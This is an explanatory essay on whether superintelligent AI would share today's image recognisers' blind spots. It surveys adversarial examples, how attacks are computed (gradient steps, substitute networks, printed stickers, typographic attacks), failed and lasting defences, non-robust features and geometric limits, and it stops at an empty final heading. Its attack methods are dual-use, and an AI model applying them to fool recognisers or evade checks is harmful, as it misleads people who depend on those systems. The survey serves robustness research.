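# Would superintelligent systems share the perceptual blind spots of today's image recognisers?

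## What an image recogniser's blind spot is

An image recogniser is a trained neural network that takes an image and returns a label or description. People use them to sort photographs and to look for disease in X-rays, and on some tests they are more accurate than people. They also fail on some images that anyone could recognise. A blind spot is a class of such images on which a recogniser systematically fails. The question is whether a superintelligent system, meaning a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task, would have the same blind spots, different ones, or none.

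In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, a network built at Google, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then worked out whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the network's error, and shifted every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that raised the error. The amount corresponded to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look identical to a person. When given the added pattern alone, GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern did not contain a hidden gibbon.

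Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had discovered the effect a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They named the altered images "adversarial examples" and wrote of the networks' "intrinsic blind spots". Their slower method was to pick a wrong label and have an optimisation routine search for the smallest change that would produce it. They used it to get a network to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. When they covered handwritten digits in random noise until a person could hardly read them, a network still labelled about half correctly, but calculated changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

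They also found that images altered to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on entirely different examples. Across six small digit classifiers, images made to fool one produced error rates of 2% to 87% on the others, with the highest rates between the simplest models. Even this uneven transfer between separately trained networks suggests that the fault lies partly in what the networks learn from the data, and less in the accidents of one training run.

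### From pixels to an answer

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, that record brightness. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains how a convolutional network slides small filters, typically 3-by-3 blocks of numbers, across this grid. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results, so one filter might respond to horizontal edges and another to vertical ones. Further layers apply filters to the output of earlier layers, and "pooling" steps shrink the grid by keeping only the strongest response in each small area. The last layers turn the result into a probability for each possible label. The network learns its filters through training, which compares its output with the correct label and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that reduces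 the error.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which drops the sliding filters of convolutional networks. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about the patch's position, and then lets every patch exchange information with every other in each layer. A convolutional network is built to treat neighbouring pixels as related, whereas a vision transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from large amounts of data. When trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them.

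CLIP differs from both in its training data. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector. Training moves the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, using 32,768 image-caption pairs at each step. To label a new image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. The image network can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer.

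A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) describes the usual design. An image encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, a small network called a projector converts them into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes image and text together and writes an answer. The encoder is often CLIP or a close relative, which has become the standard choice according to *MS-Resampler* (2026). A weakness in CLIP can pass into much larger systems because the language model receives information about the image only through the encoder and projector.

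It is hard to tell from such a model's internal representations whether it uses the picture at all. When Wang and colleagues replaced the image vectors with random noise in 13 models, accuracy on a standard test fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but the usual measures of how closely image and text representations match barely changed. A model's answers are therefore better evidence of blind spots than how well its internal representations seem to match.

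### Three kinds of blind spot

The panda is an example of a deliberate alteration, where somebody changes an image to cause an error. The change need not be invisible, or even digital. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes altered pictures that still fooled a recogniser after being printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone. Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* reports that a garish sticker made by researchers at Google caused a recogniser to label a banana as a toaster. A person can easily see both the sticker and the banana.

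Recognisers also make errors that no attacker has caused. A photograph contains many cues to what it shows, such as outline, surface pattern and colour. In ordinary photographs these cues agree, so things shaped like cats also have cat fur. A recogniser can therefore score well while relying on cues that people give little weight, as many networks do when they identify objects by texture rather than shape. The difference stays hidden until the recogniser is given an image in which the cues disagree.

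Models can also fail at simple visual tasks, such as counting objects or following one line through a tangle, even when nobody has tampered with the image and no cues conflict. A model may name all the objects in a picture correctly and still miscount them. This kind of failure mainly affects multimodal models, because a network that only returns labels isn't asked to do these tasks.

Fixing one of these blind spots doesn't necessarily fix the others, because the usual remedies address different problems. A recogniser immune to all tiny changes in pixel values could still mistake a cat's outline filled with elephant skin for an elephant, because that image differs from every cat photograph by far more than a tiny change. A recogniser that goes by outline exactly as people do still calculates its output from pixel values, so an attacker can still look for small changes that alter the output.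 Counting is a separate problem because CLIP's training rewards it for telling the right caption from thousands of wrong ones, which it can often do without counting the objects.

CLIP has one kind of robustness but lacks another. Radford and colleagues found that it coped much better with unfamiliar kinds of ordinary, unaltered images than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy. But Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

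### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Deliberate alterations are the kind with an exact definition. Write x for an image as a list of pixel values, c for its correct label, and δ for a list of changes, one for each value. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

- the label to which the network gives the highest probability for x + δ is not c, and
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of the change (its norm) is at most some small limit ε.

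Salvatore and colleagues measure the size of a change to an image by the L∞ norm, the largest change made to any single pixel value. This is the most common of several measures for small photographs. They set the limit, ε, at 8/255, as is usual for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may move up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range.

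The limit is only a rough measure of whether a person would still see the same thing. The toaster sticker exceeds it, although a person can still easily see the banana. Shifting a finely patterned picture sideways by one pixel, which nobody would notice, can also exceed it. A network that resisted every change within the limit would have passed one well-defined test, but an attacker could still try other kinds of change.

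Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly both unchanged and under every change within the limit. It can be far below ordinary accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues examined a convolutional network that labelled 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%, meaning that each image it labelled correctly could be changed within the limit so that the network mislabelled it.

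Nobody can measure robust accuracy exactly, because each image has too many permitted versions to test. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take up to 17 values, the number of permitted versions has nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers instead run a set of strong attacks and count an image as safe if all of them fail. A better attack might succeed where these failed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

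Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces, which makes the second network's output change more smoothly. It appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), then wrote three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

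OpenAI's account explains how a defence can look much better than it is. Most attacks use the gradient, the calculation that shows which way to push each pixel value. A defence can flatten the gradient, which makes adversarial examples harder to find, without correcting the network's wrong answers. The attacker can then train a substitute network that imitates the defended one and compute adversarial examples on the substitute, which often fool the original too.

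The main defence that has lasted is adversarial training, in which a developer trains the network on correctly labelled images altered to fool it. Aleksander Madry and colleagues described it as two nested problems in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The inner problem is to find the permitted change to an image that most increases the current network's error. The outer problem is to adjust the network to reduce that error, and then the search repeats.

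Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a quick version of this training on a network that reads handwritten digits, using digits altered by a one-step gradient attack. The network's error rate against that same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though a stronger attack could well have caused more errors. It was still, on average, 81.4% confident in its wrong answers. Training on randomly altered digits hardly helped, leaving the error rate between 86% and 91%, presumably because random changes almost never point in the harmful directions.

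Blind spots reflect the difference between average-case performance, which is how well a system does on ordinary inputs, and worst-case performance, which is how well it does on inputs chosen to defeat it. Standard training improves average performance over a collection of examples. OpenAI notes that the examples a model encounters are a very small part of all possible inputs, and that resisting an attacker requires good output on the rest as well.

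### What it would mean to avoid blind spots

People who ask whether a future system will have blind spots can mean at least three things by it, and the answers may differ.

They may mean fewer errors on ordinary images. This is average-case performance, and the usual benchmarks measure it.

Someone who wants a recogniser without blind spots may want its errors to resemble a person's. Two recognisers can both score 95% while one fails on blurred pictures that people also find hard and the other fails on sharp pictures of everyday things. Only the second has a blind spot in the sense used here. Making errors more human can conflict with making fewer of them, since a system that read blurred pictures better than any person would make fewer errors but less human ones. A system whose errors were exactly like a person's could still be deceived, because camouflage and optical illusions work on people.

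Or they may mean no exploitable errors, which is by far the strictest of the three standards because it concerns the worst case. One failure among billions of possible images barely changes a benchmark score, but it matters a great deal if somebody can search for that image and present it on purpose. The network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy does well by the first standard but fails this one completely. Anish Athalye, then a graduate student at MIT, told Scientific American that neural networks were already superhuman in some domains, yet "it seems that we can trick them pretty easily".

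A superintelligent system is by definition one that far exceeds people in practically every cognitive task. Seeing is a cognitive task, so such a system should make fewer errors than people do on ordinary images. The definition leaves open whether its remaining errors would resemble a person's. It also leaves open whether an attacker could find images that defeat the system, because people usually judge skill at a task by typical performance.

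No superintelligent system exists to test, so all evidence on these open points is indirect, and each kind needs its own assumption to apply to such a system. A mathematical result holds for any recogniser that meets its premises, but nobody knows whether a superintelligent system would meet them. Trends across small and large models are useful only if they continue well beyond the range anyone has measured. Human vision shows how well one existing system resists small changes, but it evolved, and a superintelligent system might work quite differently. Go programs already outplay the best people, so researchers can check directly whether superhuman skill and exploitable errors can occur together. However, this evidence comes from a single board game, and the programs' input is a board position rather than a photograph.

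## Arguments about whether greater capability removes the blind spots

AI safety researchers have often assumed that blind spots will disappear on their own as AI systems become more capable. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from a research nonprofit, disputes that assumption but also sets out the reasoning behind it, which it calls a "glimmer of hope". The reasoning has three premises:

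- Blind spots are symptoms of limited competence.
- A system that performs at or above human level represents what it sees at least as well as a person does.
- Representations that good are no easier to exploit than a person's.

If all three are true, a superintelligent system would be no easier to fool than a person, but not necessarily impossible to fool.

A separate argument is that a capable system might correct for its blind spots by finding its own weaknesses and retraining itself, looking again when unsure, or checking an image against other sensors. These methods could work even if all three premises were false.

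### Whether blind spots come from limited competence

Today's systems have glaring gaps in ability. The FAR.AI essay points out that even a Go program far stronger than any human struggles with positions that call for careful counting. The essay considers the view that current systems provide only "a facsimile of intelligence" and that truly intelligent ones would naturally lose many of these problems. FAR.AI found this plausible but was "deeply uncertain". The essay also notes that capability often brings some robustness. For example, recognisers resist adversarial examples better if developers first train them on a broad collection of images.

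Separately trained networks often fail on the same adversarial examples, which is one reason to doubt that greater capability would remove the blind spots. Zack M. Davis argued in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, that if the failures were accidental quirks, like bugs in hastily written programs, different networks should have different ones. A reader replied that programmers solving the same puzzle often write the same bug. Shared failures are therefore only weak evidence that the blind spots would persist, since learners of limited ability may all go wrong at the same hard point.

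Davis also recalled a disagreement from 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected networks to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical to a person but that the network gets wrong. He thought no feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that labelling every slightly altered image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than labelling most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both. Davis thought newer experiments gave some support to Christiano's side. But even if Christiano is right, a larger network would still need adversarial training.

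FAR.AI researchers suggested measuring how ordinary and robust accuracy change as models and training datasets grow. If robust accuracy rises faster, the gap will eventually close, as the premise predicts. If it rises more slowly, the gap will widen, and a larger share of more capable systems' abilities will be open to attack. In 2023 the researchers knew of no quantitative laws describing these trends. A fair comparison would also need to hold the training method fixed, because adversarial training can make a model of any size more robust.

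### Whether capable systems come to see as people do

The premise that a superintelligent system would represent images "at least as well" as a person is ambiguous. It could mean that the system predicts more from images than a person does, or that it groups things as people do. Because a blind spot is a failure by human standards, the argument that greater capability removes blind spots works only if the system both predicts more and, to some extent, groups things as people do.

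The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed, offers a reason to expect greater capability to remove the blind spots. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most details of a thing but keeps those that help predict its effects on everything else. For example, to predict what a gear will do to the rest of a machine, an engineer needs its angle of rotation and can ignore nearly everything else about it. According to the hypothesis, the structure of the world favours certain summaries, so many different kinds of mind will arrive at them. In a strong version, there is a single best set. In a weaker version, there is a small range of useful concepts, and a machine that learns enough of them will probably learn ours too.

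In vision, "tiger" is a plausible natural abstraction. Tigers have a characteristic shape and move and behave in predictable ways, so the concept is useful to any system that has to predict what happens next. CLIP provides some evidence that different systems converge on such concepts. Researchers found a unit in it that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". The unit seems to track something much more like a human concept than a pattern of pixels.

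Networks that identify animals by their fur seem to be a counterexample to the hypothesis, but its supporters reply that relying on texture belongs to a middle stage of development. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, drew a curve of how easily people can understand models' concepts as models become stronger. On his curve, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and fall into a "valley of confused abstractions". Models closer to human ability become easier to understand again because their concepts are clearer and more like ours.

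The kind of training data may matter as much as the strength of the model. People learn to see in a moving, three-dimensional world, where noticing a predator's overall shape is more useful for survival than studying its fur. A recogniser trained on still photographs never has to predict where an animal will move next. If this difference explains why recognisers rely on texture, models trained on video should rely more on shape than models of the same size trained on photographs, and adding more photographs might not be enough to correct the problem.

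Olah's curve falls again beyond human ability, because very strong models may develop concepts that people find alien. One defender of the hypothesis likewise allowed that a system with enormous hardware could use concepts too large for a human brain. The hypothesis therefore gives more reason to expect human-like vision in systems near our own level than in a superintelligent one. However, alien concepts need not cause blind spots. Quantum mechanics is much stranger to most people than classical physics, but it still gives the right answers about everyday objects.

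The premise would gain support if, as models became more accurate, a growing share of their remaining errors were on images that people also get wrong, including images unlike those in training. It would lose support if accuracy kept rising while the errors stayed just as different from ours. If the errors became more like ours until models reached human accuracy, then less like ours beyond it, that would fit Olah's curve, and extrapolating from today's models to a superintelligent system would be unreliable.

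### Scale or deliberate correction

Readers of Davis's post argued about whether networks had already left the valley. One of them, Wei Dai, wrote that adversarial examples suggest current systems give too much weight to pixel-level detail and answer confidently even when the evidence conflicts, as when the detail points to one label and the overall shape to another. He suspected that adversarial training only patches the symptoms.

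Another reader replied that researchers had found the emphasis on fine detail to "not be true at scale", and that it seemed specific to convolutional networks. The main evidence was a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reports that this model favoured shape 87% of the time, more than any earlier model, on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People favour shape about 96% of the time.

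A sceptic then asked whether scale had caused the change or merely accompanied it. Developers had enlarged their networks while also altering the design and training to make them rely on shape. The sceptic suspected deliberate correction because a benchmark for shape reliance existed. The other reader answered that people had predicted the effect of scale long before anyone could test it. A successful prediction is some evidence for scale, but it can't rule out the other changes as causes.

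Other researchers offer explanations that don't depend on scale. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks that pass information only forward, from input to output, rely on texture because of their architecture. On this view, more data will not fix the problem, and developers need new designs that combine information from across the whole image. Language may also affect whether models rely on shape or texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that most of the multimodal models it tested chose shape more often than texture, though less often than people do, and that simple changes to the prompt partly shifted this preference.

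If scale alone removes texture reliance, almost any much larger system should lose it. If removing it takes a better architecture or deliberate training, a superintelligent system would lose it only if somebody, or the system itself, had noticed the weakness and made that change. Researchers could test these explanations by training models of different sizes with the same architecture, data and method, and then changing the architecture, data or method one at a time.

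The readers also disagreed about whether systems with similar scores will behave similarly on unfamiliar inputs. The defender of scale argued that different architectures become more similar as they grow. The defender expected this of any learners that roughly follow the rules of probability, because enough evidence leads them to similar conclusions even from different starting assumptions. The sceptic accepted that larger systems would make fewer mistakes on familiar kinds of image but saw no reason for them to agree on unfamiliar ones. The defender conceded that such systems would not do very well on unfamiliar images, and argued that people cope with unfamiliar situations by reflecting, experimenting and talking to each other, not through their visual system alone.

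That concession limits the argument from accuracy. If shape and fur always indicate the same animal in the training images, those images contain no evidence about which cue matters more. Two networks could learn from them perfectly and still give different answers when the cues conflict. Adding a billion similar photographs wouldn't show which cue matters more, but adding drawings and photographs of statues and hairless cats might.

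Very large collections are more likely to contain such cases, which may be one reason why more data helps. Another reason, according to the defender of scale, is that a huge model would probably just memorise a small collection. The defender also estimated that a child who sees 60 frames a second for 12 hours a day takes in nearly 9.5 billion frames in ten years, compared with about 10 million images in ImageNet. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but they also show the same object from changing angles, which separate photographs rarely do.

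### Why a better learner might rely on stranger cues

The most serious objection to the optimistic argument is based on how networks learn. Training adjusts a network to use whatever predicts the correct label, whether or not people can see it. An experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues indicated that some faint patterns people miss do predict what a photograph shows. A more capable learner should be able to detect more of these patterns and use them more effectively. This would raise its ordinary accuracy, but an attacker could alter the patterns to cause errors that no person would make.

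On this account, greater capability could produce new blind spots while removing old ones. Davis summarised the idea by saying that the training process may be "too smart" rather than "too dumb". A superintelligent recogniser might, for instance, identify a dog's breed from faint regularities in its coat that people have never noticed. Changing only those regularities could make the recogniser name the wrong breed, although the dog would look the same to people.

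Using more cues could also make a system safer, because each cue can be checked against the others. If a picture has a panda's outline, face and colours, a system should treat a faint pattern associated with gibbons as suspect. Current networks often fail to do this, as GoogLeNet's confident "gibbon" shows. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) says that when several predictive cues are available, models often rely on misleading cues that are easy to separate. That sounds more like a failure to use all the evidence than excessive skill, and a more competent system might well avoid it.

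The disagreement therefore depends on how a system combines its cues as well as how many it has. Researchers could test this by altering only the patterns that people can't see and comparing weaker and stronger models. The objection would be much less convincing if the stronger models kept the right label or became less confident, and more convincing if they followed the invisible patterns more closely than the weaker models did.

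In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a broader case for expecting unfamiliar errors. They reject the idea that minds can be ranked on one scale from less to more intelligent. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and argue that there are too many possible goals and environments to combine into a single score without arbitrary choices. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". AI can far exceed people in some areas, fall below them in others, and make surprising mistakes even where it excels.

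Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare image recognition to flight, which evolved separately in different groups of animals. Similar pressures produced similar abilities by different means, so the results differ when conditions change. Likewise, a recogniser that reaches human labels by non-human methods should fail on some images that people find easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not take such failures as proof of low intelligence. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle reveals a blind spot, but optical illusions reveal blind spots in people too, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

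This is a good reason not to assume that a system that makes one absurd error is weak, or that a generally brilliant system makes none. It is less informative about how many errors would remain, because two very different methods can both become extremely reliable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that AI with uneven abilities is much more likely than AI that outperforms people in virtually every intellectual task, so part of their case is about whether a superintelligent system will ever exist rather than what it would see if it did.

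### Whether better representations are harder to exploit

Even human-like concepts can make a system vulnerable to attack. People can fool CLIP with a "typographic attack", which places misleading written words in the picture. CLIP connects words and images of the same thing, much as people do, which probably helps the attack work. A person also reads the words, but knows that a label stuck on an object may be wrong. A system therefore needs both the right concept and the ability to judge which evidence for it to trust.

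Researchers at FAR.AI had two other reasons to doubt that good performance makes a system resistant to attack. They had found that a specially trained opponent could regularly beat a Go program that outplayed the best humans. They also described a "robustness tax", the ordinary accuracy lost in making a system harder to attack. DensePure, a leading defence of 2022, correctly labelled 84% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, a level that undefended networks had reached four years earlier. If the tax persists and developers compete on ordinary accuracy, the most capable systems at any time may be especially vulnerable. However, developers could also build a system more capable than they need and trade the extra capability for robustness.

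Researchers at FAR.AI suggested that people may have adversarial examples too, but that these are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is difficult to inspect. An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate the effect of every pixel and try millions of images. An exact software copy of a person's visual system might therefore be easier to fool than the person, even though both represented images in the same way. If so, a superintelligent system could see as well as we do and still be easier to fool whenever attackers could obtain a copy of it.

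Some of Davis's readers questioned whether a classifier that resists every small change is always possible. One gave the example of classifying business plans as profitable or unprofitable, where a tiny change to a plan can sometimes greatly change the outcome. Another replied that the boundary between the two classes may be learnable even if it is complicated. The doubt applies less to everyday objects, because a photograph of a panda still shows a panda after each pixel is changed by an invisible amount.

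To test the premise that human-like representations give human-like resistance to altered images, researchers could choose models whose ordinary errors closely match people's and measure the smallest image changes that fool them. If those changes were large enough to mislead people too, the premise would seem to hold. If changes invisible to people still fooled the models, the premise would be false for those models.

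### Whether a system could repair itself

The argument from repair concerns the whole system, not just how it sees, which is the subject of the three premises. The reader who defended scale remarked that a vision model is raw perception without a "reflective error correction loop". A superintelligent system could have such a loop. It could put its own recogniser through adversarial training, and it could photograph an object from another angle, measure its depth, touch it or ask somebody. The recogniser might still have blind spots, but they would seldom lead the system to a wrong conclusion.

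Retraining requires the system to know which of its answers are wrong. Davis notes that no program can simply list a network's adversarial examples, because an altered image counts as one only if it still looks normal to people. Adversarial training usually avoids this problem by assuming that an image keeps its label under any sufficiently small change. Wei Dai points out that adversarial training also requires a description of what the attacker may do, which is hard to give when the attacker could try anything. A superintelligent system might predict human judgements well enough to supply the missing labels, but its predictions could also have blind spots.

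Looking again has a similar difficulty, because a system that checks only when it is unsure will not check an image it has confidently mislabelled. Routine checks would help, but they take time, and the same recogniser might repeat its mistake on images from a second camera. A different kind of sensor is more useful because the attacker has to fool both sensors in a consistent way. None of these checks is possible when the system receives a single image file and has no access to the scene.

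In a fair test, the attacker would know about the checks and design the image to pass them. The repair argument would gain support if systems that could re-examine images, use tools or retrain themselves kept recovering from new attacks, and if each new attack took more effort to find. It would lose support if attacks were just as easy to find after every repair.

### FAR.AI's forecast of March 2023

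Researchers at FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy. They gave a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These estimates were subjective and based partly on language models that were then well below human level.

They counted the problem as "solved" if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could permanently trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade. A system could meet this standard and still mislabel an altered panda, so the 65% chance they gave to an eventual solution overstates their confidence that blind spots would disappear.

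They hoped an early solution would come from a sudden insight or continued gradual progress. Their case for a later solution was mainly that once much of the economy depended on vulnerable systems, companies and governments would have far stronger reasons to fix them, and AI could do part of the research. They compared this with the history of codes. Attackers broke codes for centuries, including the 1975 Data Encryption Standard in 1999, but its 2001 successor has withstood wide scrutiny. Attackers would also have better AI, so a later solution depends on defences that are hard to find but very hard to break once found.

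The 35% for no solution reflected the possibility that attacks and defences would keep improving together. The authors would have been surprised if attacks from 2020 worked on the systems of 2040, but they thought newer attacks might well succeed. They also did not think human-level intelligence was enough for safety, since people can manipulate even intelligent adults into giving up their possessions or freedom, as some cults have done.

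## Mathematical explanations of why small changes fool networks

Forecasts about a far more capable system depend partly on why adversarial examples exist, and researchers disagree about that. Some think the tiny changes contain real information about the label, in which case a better learner might pick up more of it. Others see adversarial examples as defects that better training could remove. Still others argue from geometry that, because an image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, even a nearly perfect recogniser can have errors close to almost every image.

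### Learning from images that look mislabelled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known evidence that the small changes that fool networks exploit real information in images. It defines a "feature" as any number calculated from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it tends to go with the correct label, and robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted change. A non-robust feature is useful in ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse its connection with the label.

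Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Train a network in the usual way on ordinary photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick a target label, say "cat".
3. Change the pixels slightly until the network labels the photograph "cat". A person still sees a dog.
4. File the altered photograph under "cat", and treat all the other training photographs in the same way.
5. Train a new network on the altered photographs alone, then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

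To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled. In one version, Ilyas and colleagues picked the target labels at random, so the visible content did not predict the label. In a stricter version, they gave every photograph in a category the same wrong label, so that all the dogs became "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals in this version would call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing.

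| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a reduced ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same wrong label for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks must have learned most of what they knew from the tiny changes, so those changes contained patterns that are associated with cats in ordinary photographs.

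Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, making training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack, which suggests that the vulnerability comes from the data as well as the training method. On their account, adversarial examples transfer between networks because separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled set were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

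If this account is right, extra capability won't remove the problem unless developers also discourage the use of non-robust features.

### Features or defects

Some adversarial examples don't use a real feature. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a network trained on them learns nothing that helps with ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these exist. But Nakkiran had to search for examples that don't transfer, while ordinary attacks tend to produce ones that do, so bugs are probably not the usual cause.

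Gabriel Goh found another weakness in the evidence. In the random-label version, the altered images contain faint traces of the target category's robust features, and a network can get a little accuracy from those traces. This effect seems too small to explain the result.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects more broadly that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, and not just how to choose among a fixed set of labels. A superintelligent system would presumably use images for much more than labelling, so broad training might make it rely less on non-robust features.

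Another explanation that treats the vulnerability as a defect starts from superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns of activity. Because of the overlap, activating one feature also slightly activates others. An ordinary image contains few features at once, so this interference stays small. But an attacker can slightly change hundreds of features unrelated to gibbons so that their combined interference activates the "gibbon" feature.

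Researchers have found that small artificial networks are easier to fool when they pack in more features. This is only a correlation, and another explanation is that more features give an attacker more to manipulate. There is also some evidence against the superposition account. Deep, narrow networks tend to resist attacks better than shallow, wide ones, even though narrow layers should force features to overlap more. Defenders of the account reply that it is unclear whether narrow networks have more overlap in total. It is also unclear how scale should affect robustness under this account, because a larger network has more neurons to share but probably also learns more features.

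On balance, the relabelling experiment is hard to explain without real non-robust features, though defects exist too. A defect in one network is usually absent from others trained separately, so a system could catch many defects by comparing several networks. This comparison would miss an attack on a feature that all of them had learned.

### How a nearly perfect network can have errors everywhere

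Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, replaced photo recognition with a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input was a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lay on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network had to tell which sphere a point came from, which depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

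After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

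A simpler network makes it clear how errors can be so rare and yet so near. It rotates the point, calculates a weighted sum of the squared coordinates,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

and answers "outer sphere" if the total exceeds 1. It is right everywhere only if each weight α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, this network also made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, yet well over half of its weights were outside that range.

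The wrong weights caused no errors on random points because a random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so weights that are too high and too low average out. Suppose one weight is 1.2. A point on the inner sphere whose whole length lies along that coordinate gets a total of 1.2, and the network wrongly classifies it as on the outer sphere. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, but an attacker can deliberately move a point towards the badly weighted coordinates.

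Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any model of this task. If the model is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. In 500 dimensions, a model with a 1% error rate gets 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. A model that errs once in a million gets 4.75/22.4, or about 0.21. Cutting the errors ten-thousandfold only doubles their distance.

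Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. Errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single patch around a pole. Even a patch covering just 1% of the surface must reach almost to the equator, so nearly all the other points are close to an error.

So a system could be far more accurate than any person and still have an error near almost every input. The limit does not apply to a system with no errors at all, and Gilmer and colleagues' simple network reached that point when trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a robust classifier for the two spheres, where common methods fail. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the simple network from a perfect boundary and kept training it, its average loss fell while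 its worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the limit may not apply to them. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images but lay an average of 6.59 away from a digit. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Its errors were much closer than its error rate required, and better training could move them farther away without reducing their number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice.

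### Why random tests miss the problem

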